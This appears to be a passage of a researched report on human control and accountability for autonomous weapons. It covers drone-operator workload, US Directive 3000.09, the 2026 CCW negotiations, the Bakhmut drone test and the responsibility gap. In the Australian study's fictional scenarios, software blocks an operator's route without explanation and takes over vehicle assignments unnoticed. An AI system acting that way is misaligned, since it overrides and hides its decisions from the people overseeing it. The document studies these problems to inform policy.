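| 5 | 100 s | 50 s | 150 s | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 120 s | Keeps growing | 180 s | Keeps growing |
| 10 | 200 s | Keeps growing | 300 s | Keeps growing |

Explanations don't have to slow the operator down. If a good one takes 5 seconds to read but cuts the time spent studying the picture from 20 seconds to 10, each decision takes 15 seconds instead of 20. In Mercado's experiment with uncrewed vehicles, displays that revealed more of the software's reasoning did not lengthen response times. But to keep up with ten drones, the operator would have to read the explanation and decide within 12 seconds, with no slack. Cutting decisions to 12 seconds may also encourage automation bias.

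The army could give each operator fewer drones. If the limit is four per person, ten drones need three operators, two with three drones and one with four. This is the simplest solution, but it gives up some of the personnel savings that make drone teams attractive.

Another option is to group approvals. If five drones report vehicles in the same column, the operator could spend 60 seconds on the column instead of 100 seconds on five separate requests. This works well if the column is a tank platoon in open country. But if a bus has joined the column to get through a checkpoint, the operator may approve the bus along with the tanks.

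The operator could also delegate decisions within limits. For example, the drones might have permission to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for the next 30 minutes, at most four times and never within 300 metres of a building. They would request approval for any other attack. If seven of the ten requests fall within the limits, the other three take up 60 seconds of the operator's time every two minutes. But the operator would be authorising attacks on vehicles that nobody has seen yet, and relying on the software to recognise armour and measure its distance from buildings. The Brazilian proposal would rule out this option because it requires a person to approve every recommendation affecting a weapon.

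### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't fix a level of human judgment. A 2018 US government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive also doesn't require anyone to control a weapon by hand. People have to make broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it, and determine that the use will comply with the law of war. They can make all of these decisions before launch.

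Other parts of the directive are more specific:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface readily.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

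Congress has recently required the department to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the department must also notify Congress of any waiver.

The directive may change soon. In June, the president ordered an update with a deadline of 3 September. In mid-November, Gulf News still reported the American standard as "appropriate levels" of judgement.

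A flexible standard makes some sense, because twelve seconds may be plenty for a decision about a warship far from civilian shipping but far too little for one about a car in a town. However, an army under pressure can also call twelve seconds appropriate in the town, and the directive sets no minimum to rule this out. France's policy is also partly flexible. According to Gulf News, it bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the situation.

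### Meaningful human control

Many states and organisations that want a treaty prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. It means that a person must do more than press a button, but people who use the phrase disagree about what more is required.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two necessary conditions:

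- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many machines and programs stand between people and the result.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

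One way to test the tracking condition is to change one relevant fact. Suppose a drone is about to attack a tank and the crew climb out with their hands up. If the drone, its software and its operator together would still attack, the system is not responding to the surrender. The test is the same whether the operator or the software is supposed to notice.

The overworked operator can approve every attack and still fail the test. If 12 seconds is too short to notice the raised hands, the attack goes ahead just as it would if nobody were watching. The tracing condition might still hold, because a commander who assigned ten drones to one person may have known what would happen.

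Conversely, a weapon can meet both conditions with no one in the loop. A ship's defence gun might reliably ignore everything except incoming missiles, and its officers might know when it fails. The two conditions therefore describe control better than the loop labels do, but they are harder to apply because someone has to decide which reasons matter and how often the system may miss them. A drone that recognises surrender in 95 of 100 tests responds to the right reason most of the time, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold for judging whether that is enough.

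Neither condition requires the machine to generate explanations, but the tracing condition requires a person to understand the machine, and explanations are one way to achieve that. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from the coalition Stop Killer Robots similarly calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. Functional understanding means knowing what the system does and when it fails, so the kind of handler Wood proposes could have it without being able to read a neural network.

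### The drone test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported what may be the first time drones killed soldiers with nobody in or on the loop. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, described a test from about two years earlier. Ukrainian forces programmed ten quadcopters and launched them towards Russian positions. After launch, the crews had no video and no radio link to the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy told the magazine, in an interview quoted by UNITED24 Media. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

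The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones' setting as an instruction to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and treats the report as unconfirmed. This caution is justified because the only public evidence is Kokhanovskyy's account. Ukrainian rules now require people to verify targets in the final stage, although UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons.

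If the account is accurate, people chose the area and the software found the targets in it. This is easy to classify as "out of the loop", because no one was in the loop after launch, but that label leaves open whether choosing the area was enough human oversight.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't bind Ukraine, but it is a useful comparison. It would classify the quadcopters as autonomous weapons, because "anything in this area" is not a specific target group that an operator has selected, but it would not automatically prohibit them. The commanders had decided where, when and why to attack, and a reviewer would ask whether those decisions were careful enough and whether the drones would stay within the area. Without a link, the drones could not have alerted an operator if something went wrong, so they would have had to stop by themselves, and the published accounts don't mention whether they could.

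The test probably meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition but fails their tracking condition. The people who launched the drones seem to have known what the drones would do. But a drone that attacks everything it sees cannot respond to a soldier who surrenders, a wounded man or a medic. Careful planners might have accounted for civilians in advance by choosing an area without any, but they could not have ensured that no Russian soldier would be wounded or surrender, especially during an attack by ten drones.

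Explainable software would not have changed this result, because the problem is that the drones' rule leaves out reasons that ought to stop an attack. The rule, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, is short and easy to understand, and a log could have accurately recorded that the drones attacked each target because it was in the area.

### When a drone loses its link

Jamming can cut off human oversight of a drone in the middle of an attack. Suppose an operator approves an attack on an army truck at a crossroads, and the link fails 30 seconds before impact. A bus then pulls up beside the truck. The drone can break off the attack, continue towards the truck or look for a different target.

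Under the US definition, the weapon becomes autonomous if it looks for a different target, but remains semi-autonomous if it continues towards the truck, because the operator selected the truck. It is still classed as semi-autonomous after a bus arrives, even though the operator approved an attack on a truck at an empty crossroads.

An approval may still be useful after 30 seconds. An artillery shell can be in the air for longer than that, and nobody can call it back either. The risk depends on how quickly the scene can change, so continuing may be reasonable on an isolated track but reckless in a town.

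If the drone broke off its attack whenever the link failed, this would protect the bus, but the enemy could then protect every truck by jamming the link. Armies that face heavy jamming are unlikely to accept this rule. The drone could instead continue only if its software detected nobody new near the target. It would then respond to the relevant reason even without a link, as the tracking condition requires. However, if the software missed one bus in ten, the drone would hit those buses.

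The operator can also choose the response for each target before launch. For example, the drone might continue if the target is on a forest track, break off if it is within 200 metres of a building, and never look for a new target. This is also delegation within limits, and it works only if the people who set the limits know something about the place.

### The expert group's text of September 2026

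States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements of an instrument", text that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding document.

A central question was when people must exercise control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, the group's working draft from December 2025, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that In den Bosch had asked states whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether this wording accepts more indirect control in some situations, for instance before the weapon starts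 to operate autonomously. The Bakhmut test is an extreme case of such indirect control.

The draft before the group at the start of September was fairly specific. Bonnie Docherty's statement to the meeting, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), lists four parts of its paragraph on human control:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
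- limits on matters such as the scale, area and duration of use, the types of target and the number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

An operator who delegates decisions to ten drones for 30 minutes in one valley could comply with the second of these requirements. The fourth would be difficult to meet for a drone without a communications link, unless a timer or boundary that switches off the weapon counts as deactivation.

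The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of Saturday after In den Bosch proposed stopping the clock so that it could finish. By then, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text. It still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covered only the law of war instead of all international law.

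A weaker requirement replaced some of these words. In the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch describes a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript, records why the wording had changed the day before adoption. In den Bosch considered it hard to guarantee that the weapon is understood, as the previous draft required, so the new draft called for ensuring that it *can be* understood. An army could satisfy the new wording by providing a good manual, even if the operator on duty had never read it.

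Losing predictability and reliability is probably more serious for lawful use than losing explainability, since attackers can sometimes foresee a weapon's effects without an explanation. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to keep four properties, including these three, because they help put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

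The group also agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. There is an exception for attacks on a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified, but not for attacks in which the weapon chooses its own targets within a category. The quadcopters near Bakhmut would therefore fall under the description, as would a drone sent to attack any tank it finds.

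States that accepted the text do not all interpret it the same way. Türkiye stated in the same session that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control during every phase of a weapon's use. It also considers autonomous navigation and self-protection acceptable within human-authorised limits. This reading would allow a drone to fly home after losing its link.

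Even the position of the word "human" mattered. Docherty had urged states to attach it to both "judgment" and "control", while Türkiye and the chair spoke of "control and human judgment". The text also did not adopt the word "meaningful". The meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a September side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### What states and the Red Cross want

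The United States favours voluntary norms over a treaty. Like Russia, it argues that existing law is sufficient. The US directive sets a standard that varies with the circumstances, which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that required one form of control for everyone.

Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form and method of that control. In the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. They might do so in some cases, such as when they misidentify vehicles less often than tired soldiers do. That would justify permitting a weapon that has proved more accurate, but not letting each state decide for itself what control means.

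The states that want a treaty argue that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group at the November conference, according to Jurist. Austria wants humans to remain in control at all times and warns that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to an attack by ten quadcopters. But they don't specify whether a commander who chose the area half an hour before the attack has done enough to comply, and states can interpret them in opposite ways. A treaty could settle this, for example by setting a maximum area or duration, but a single limit would work poorly for both the open sea and a city.

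Support for negotiations has grown quickly, though the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a joint statement in September 2025 by 42 states declaring they were ready to negotiate. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the CCW's members, or about 55%. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but Jurist describes these as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

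The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with two limits that the expert group's text lacks. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could be used in any realistic battle without putting civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

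The other limit would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying only ordinary passengers by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to become civilian in that time. Earlier drafts contained this restriction.

These proposals are easier to apply than a general standard of control, because an inspector can check what a weapon is built to attack. They would have prohibited the Bakhmut test whether or not its planners had used good judgement. They would also prohibit an autonomous weapon that could reliably tell fighters from civilians and recognise surrender, if anyone ever built one.

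### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the expert group's text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

Løvold, who is critical of the outcome, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, which meant states had not agreed on them. On Friday, the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol" and, after several more changes, "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions".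 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide after drafting it whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to Jurist, Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

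The mandate goes beyond discussion and commits states to drafting, but any one of them can block a binding result, and Russia and the United States have both opposed one. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, and obtained each treaty in little more than a year. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

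## Who is accountable when an autonomous system causes unlawful harm

States disagree about how much control people must have over autonomous weapons, but they broadly agree that a machine cannot be held accountable. The expert group's draft text stated that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, a point that Stop Killer Robots welcomed in March 2026. This leaves open which people or institutions must answer for a death, and how.

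### Six kinds of responsibility

Suppose an army colonel orders a drone attack on military trucks on a road at dusk. An operator enters the search area and launches the drone, which soon loses its link to the operator. Its detector labels a minibus as a military truck, and the drone kills nine passengers. An inquiry finds that engineers at the company that built the detector had seen it make this mistake at dusk, and that their managers left the result out of the manual.

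| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Who bears it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributing to the harm | The drone, the operator, the colonel and the company |
| Moral blame | Deserving criticism for a choice | Mainly the managers who hid the result |
| Criminal guilt | Committing an offence with the state of mind it requires | Possibly nobody for a war crime, though the managers may have broken national law |
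| State responsibility | A state's duty to make up for a breach of international law | The state, if the army neglected feasible precautions |
| Manufacturer's liability | Paying for harm from a defective product | The company, if the law lets the families sue it |
| Duty to give an account | Explaining what happened and why | The colonel, the defence ministry and the company |

The operator helped cause the deaths but may have done nothing wrong. The colonel may deserve no blame and still owe the families an explanation. If the manual had contained the warning and the colonel had ignored it, most of the blame would move to the colonel and the company might owe nothing, but the case against the state would be at least as strong.

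### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.

A manufacturer normally transfers control of a machine to its user through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

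Matthias argues that machines that keep learning disrupt this arrangement. A Mars rover, for example, might photograph the ground it crosses, record how difficult each stretch was and use these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that nobody told it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so their designers cannot eliminate every error in advance. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, and wants morality and law to address the resulting gap in responsibility.

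Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
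- The commanding officer sent the aircraft on its mission but did not choose this target.
- The machine cannot be a proper object of punishment unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Destroying it would not otherwise punish it.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the people it kills. Killing enemies without this accountability treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to answer for what they do. An army could declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair to a commander who couldn't control the weapon. Because holding nobody responsible would be unfair to the dead, Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

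### How well the premises hold up

The programmers could not foresee the particular act, but they may have foreseen that kind of act. If a detector mislabels 2% of minibuses and the army's drones will encounter 500, the company should expect about ten mistakes, even though it cannot know which minibuses will be mislabeled. Matthias considers such statistics useless for assigning responsibility because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But people are often responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, as when an officer shells a target beside a school without knowing which shell will miss.

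The premise is stronger for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed and for machines that change after they leave their makers, like the rover. A drone whose weights stay fixed after testing flies with the same network that the testers examined.

The colonel chose the weapon, the road and the hour, but not the minibus. Sparrow accepts that commanders may be responsible for using a weapon whose autonomy only makes it hard to predict, much as they would be for firing long-range artillery. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails when the machine really chooses its own targets, but did not think the weapons of 2007 did so. A drone that attacks whatever scores highest as "truck" doesn't either, because it has learned to sort images and has no reasons of its own for killing anyone.

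Accountability is harder to assign when software agents set goals and make plans. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn that unexpected behaviour by such agents in a battlefield management system could produce unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting, though somebody would still have decided to connect the agents to weapons.

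The premise that nobody can punish a machine is the strongest of the three, at least for now. Sparrow adds that a machine capable of being punished would defeat its own purpose. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but people would have to care about the death of such a machine as they do about a soldier's. But this premise creates a gap only if neither the programmers nor the commanders are responsible.

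Sparrow's list of candidates may also be too short. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. In the minibus case, these might include the officers who approved the detector and those who wrote the rules for using it. If a dozen people each made a small mistake, the families may find that almost as unsatisfying as having no one to hold responsible, but the army can correct each mistake.

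Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone should agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. A named person would then have to answer for the minibus, as a minister may resign over a subordinate's mistake. But agreeing in advance does not establish criminal intent, and imprisoning that person would be the unfairness that worries Sparrow. The proposal is better suited to securing resignations and public explanations.

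Claiming that there is an accountability gap can also give people an excuse. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm. A colonel who ignored a warning about using a detector at dusk should not escape blame because the detector is a black box.

### Whoever deploys the weapon

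The simplest answer is that a weapon is a tool and its user is responsible for what it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013), a response to a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots", opens with Seneca's remark that a sword is "a tool in the killer's hands". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) attributes to Schmitt the position that those who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for the results and for their assessment of precautions.

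This reply focuses on a decision a person actually made. It works well if the colonel read the warning and launched at dusk anyway. But a person can be answerable for a launch without being guilty of a war crime, because international criminal law also requires a particular state of mind.

### Articles 30 and 28 of the Rome Statute

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted this as requiring virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

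| What the colonel meant or knew | Likely result under Article 30 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to kill the passengers | Intent |
| Knew the drone would hit every vehicle on a road full of minibuses | Intent, because the deaths were virtually certain |
| Knew the detector mislabelled 2% of minibuses, and hoped for the best | Awareness of a risk, probably not enough |
| Never read the test report | Negligence, not enough |

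The third row becomes less clear when an army uses many drones. With an error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one mistake among 500 minibuses is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 99.99%, if the errors are independent. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel was virtually certain the drones would hit a minibus at some point. The defence would reply that the colonel had no such certainty about the attack that killed these nine people. Expecting an occasional mistake is also different from directing an attack at civilians, the crime the prosecutor would most naturally charge.

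Article 28 sets a lower standard for military commanders, who can be guilty of crimes that their forces commit. It has several conditions:

1. The forces were under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control.
2. They committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly.
3. The commander "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about it.
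4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The second condition is the main obstacle. A drone cannot form criminal intent, a problem that *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls a mens rea gap, after the Latin term for a guilty mind. If the operator had no criminal intent either, there may be no crime that the colonel failed to prevent. A colonel who negligently launches a drone that kills nine bus passengers may therefore have committed no crime under the statute, even though the colonel could go to prison for negligently failing to stop soldiers from murdering them.

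The third condition is also a problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before it does harm. The colonel may also have authorised the attack long before it happened, which makes it easier to deny knowing what the drone would do. This excuse gets weaker with each incident. A colonel who knows that one drone hit a minibus at dusk has been warned before launching another in the same conditions.

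The argument that commanders are liable for what they should have known or prevented is therefore only partly right about the International Criminal Court. It applies better to national military law, where a court-martial may be able to try an officer for dereliction of duty or negligent killing. These cases depend on whether the army is willing to prosecute its own officers.

### Reparation without a guilty individual

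A state can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army, counts as the conduct of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that when a state body deploys an autonomous system, it makes no difference who or what carried out the action. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof likewise proposes "war torts," for which states would be responsible instead of individuals.

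In the minibus case, someone would have to show that the state broke the law, but would not have to prove what the colonel was thinking. The breach might be that the army could have checked the detector at dusk and didn't. Civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach. The official review of the Kabul strike, for example, found no violation of law.

Collecting reparation is also difficult. State immunity usually prevents families from suing a foreign state in their own courts over the acts of its army, so they may depend on their government to make a claim for them. If the treasury pays, the officers who chose the drone may have little reason to choose more carefully next time.

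### Castellanos-Jankiewicz on drones that nobody observes

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, published his argument on 13 November 2026, three days before the Geneva conference opened. He argues that current rules fail when a drone operates without a link:

1. The link is gone, so only what people did before the launch can count towards their liability.
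2. Before the launch, they chose a category of target. The software learned what that category looks like, but nobody showed it the object it would attack.
3. Nobody can verify what the drone saw or targeted, even after the strike.
4. The attack may violate the duty to verify targets, but no human took part in the final selection.
5. Criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

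His example is the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, in which the operators reportedly set the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. He writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim".

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that the law treats each attack as the result of a separate decision, while a decision to kill may emerge from many connected sensors and drones. The three drones that skipped the same bridge are a simple example.

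He proposes enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. The expert group's report covers human control before and during deployment, but in his view it leaves a gap for weapons that nobody observes and assigns no responsibility to companies.

He is right about the weakness of the criminal law, as Article 30 shows. But his argument depends heavily on the word "unforeseeably" in its last step. It is hard to see why anyone should go to prison for deaths that a careful commander could not have foreseen. If a careful commander could have foreseen them, the decision to launch was itself a fault, whether or not anyone was watching later. The lack of observation makes it harder to prove what happened, but people can still judge the earlier decision, just as they can judge the decision to lay a naval mine that nobody watches.

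He goes too far in calling the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice "an obsolete legal fiction". People chose the petrol station, programmed the drone and sent it into a city. Officials and soldiers who can make deliberate choices would also have to carry out any new duties for states.

The proposal for state duties does not specify who would enforce them. States are already responsible for what their armed forces do, so new rules would have to add something, such as a duty to test a weapon under jamming, to disclose failures or to compensate victims without proof of a breach. The last of these would help most in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's example, because families can rarely find out what an unobserved drone detected. But the states most likely to owe the money would have to agree to this duty, and the Geneva conference did not even obtain a mandate for a binding treaty.

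Company liability could change behaviour more directly. Suppose a test at dusk costs $1 million and would prevent deaths for which courts would award $5 million. Running the test saves the company $4 million if it is liable for the deaths, but otherwise the company has a financial reason to skip it. Liability would also have given the managers in the minibus case less to gain from hiding the result.

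Holding companies liable raises several difficulties. Companies can protect themselves by listing every imaginable failure in the manual, which moves responsibility to the army without making the drone safer. In the United States, a contractor that followed government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about may have a complete defence. Holding every supplier liable would also be unreasonable. The Zaporizhzhia drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, but Nvidia did not choose the drone's target. Liability makes more sense for a company that trained the targeting software and knew how it failed.

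### What explanations change

*Moral Machines on the Battlefield*, an article by Nicholas Carroll (2026) in the Australian defence journal The Forge, recommends explainable AI and logs of decisions as ways to reduce the responsibility gap, even at some cost in performance. How much they can do depends on the kind of gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* lists four:

| Gap | Problem | What an explanation could do |
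|---|---|---|
| Culpability | It would be wrong to blame anyone for the harm | Reveal that someone was at fault, or confirm that nobody was |
| Moral accountability | The people involved cannot explain a decision to others | Supply the missing reasons, if it is faithful |
| Public accountability | Citizens get no explanation from public institutions | Nothing, unless the institution publishes it |
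| Active responsibility | Nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm | Make someone aware of a danger |

The last row matters most for the argument of Matthias and Sparrow. Saliency maps can prompt a test that exposes a weakness, as with the tanks on tarmac. If such a test shows that the company's detector mislabels 30% of minibuses at dusk, the failure becomes foreseeable. The company then has to correct it or warn the army, and a colonel who receives the warning has a clear reason not to launch at dusk. If the colonel launches anyway, the claim that nobody could have known will be much harder to make.

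If the law punished only actual knowledge, a company would have an incentive not to examine its system, because it would be legally safer without saliency maps. A standard based on what a careful developer should have known removes that advantage.

Explanations can also move blame to the wrong person. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how people may blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human nearest the machine absorbs the blame and protects the larger system that failed.

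Suppose the drone had kept its link, and the operator had 12 seconds to approve the attack. The screen showed a dim picture and the text "Army truck: high cab, covered cargo area". The operator approved. At the inquiry, the army could point out that the software displayed reasons for the identification and the operator accepted them. Without the text, investigators might have asked sooner why the army allowed only 12 seconds to identify a vehicle at dusk.

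Putting other trained operators in the same position is one way to check whether blaming the original operator is fair. If 20 of them see the same picture and text for 12 seconds, without knowing the outcome, and 18 approve the attack, punishing the original operator would not make the next attack safer. If only two approve, the original operator may have been careless. An explanation makes operators more responsible only if it contains information that would let a careful operator spot the mistake, and they have the time and authority to act on it.

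### An Australian study of one operator with many vehicles

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group examined these problems in a report dated July 2021. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) studied an imagined future version of Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States developed together. Allied IMPACT lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles by choosing "plays", such as searching an area. The software then suggests a vehicle and a plan.

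In a 2018 exercise, one operator managed 17 vehicles with this system. That would normally take a team of 68, at about four people per vehicle. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether the operator's rank should rise accordingly, since one person would be in charge of decisions that dozens used to make. They also ask how many vehicles one person can manage while still being reasonably accountable for them.

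The report found several ways in which the design of such a system could make it unfair to blame the operator:

- **Missing records of attention.** Operators had no way to acknowledge a message, so the logs could not show whether they had seen it or were too busy to respond.
- **Limited choices.** An operator might know a better plan than any of the available plays but be unable to select it.
- **Hidden information.** A future version might monitor operators' voices and eye movements, and show them less when they seem overloaded. The information it withholds could turn out to be vital.
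- **Decisions that add up.** The software might make many low-risk decisions by itself that together create a serious risk.

In one of the report's fictional scenarios, an operator wants to send a drone on an urgent surveillance mission by a short route through civilian airspace. Air traffic control has no objection, but the software blocks the route without showing why. The operator cannot reach the person in charge of that part of the system and accepts the longer route, and the drone arrives after the mission has ended. A log showing that the operator approved the plan would be misleading unless it also showed the rejected route and the lack of an override.

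In another scenario, the software classifies a tired operator as overloaded and starts assigning vehicles itself. It does not reassign vehicles that the operator has already given low-priority jobs, so its choices get worse as the remaining vehicles run out. The screen reports each assignment, which formally counts as informing the operator, but the operator is busy with a complicated task and notices too late.

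These scenarios are thought experiments. One person did the work in about eight weeks, and the research system was never meant for deployment. The scenarios are still useful because they show which design choices engineers can change before anyone gets hurt.

Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Australia's defence department set out when operators and commanders will be accountable for decisions made by or with AI. Such a framework would have to specify which decisions software may make alone and how much people need to know about the software's recommendation before they approve it. The Australian Defence Force has since published policy settings for its use of AI, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

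The report considers two models of accountability. One would spread responsibility among everyone who contributed to a decision, including designers. This would give developers a reason to consider the risks early, but a badly designed version could unfairly shift the blame to them. The other would treat the operator as the software's commander, accountable even for decisions the software makes alone. This fits the existing hierarchy, but it would be fair only if the operator had suitable training and rank. In the blocked-route scenario, the operator would also need the power to overrule the software.

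## What records can show after a strike

Investigators need to find out what a drone did before anyone can fairly decide who should answer for its mistake. Suppose the drone in the minibus case dropped a bomb and returned with its log intact, and one entry reads "19:42:07, frame 5,210, military truck, 0.83, attack". If the log is genuine, investigators know what the software did, but not why the detector gave a minibus that score or whether anyone is to blame for the nine deaths.

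### From a log to a finding of responsibility

| | In the minibus case | Additional evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Log (what happened) | The detector returned "military truck, 0.83" and the drone attacked | A reliable recorder |
| Explanation (why) | In the poor light, the detector could not pick out the windows | The detector itself, and tests of what changes its output |
| Finding of responsibility (who answers) | The company's managers should have warned the army | A legal or moral rule, and proof of what people knew and could have done |

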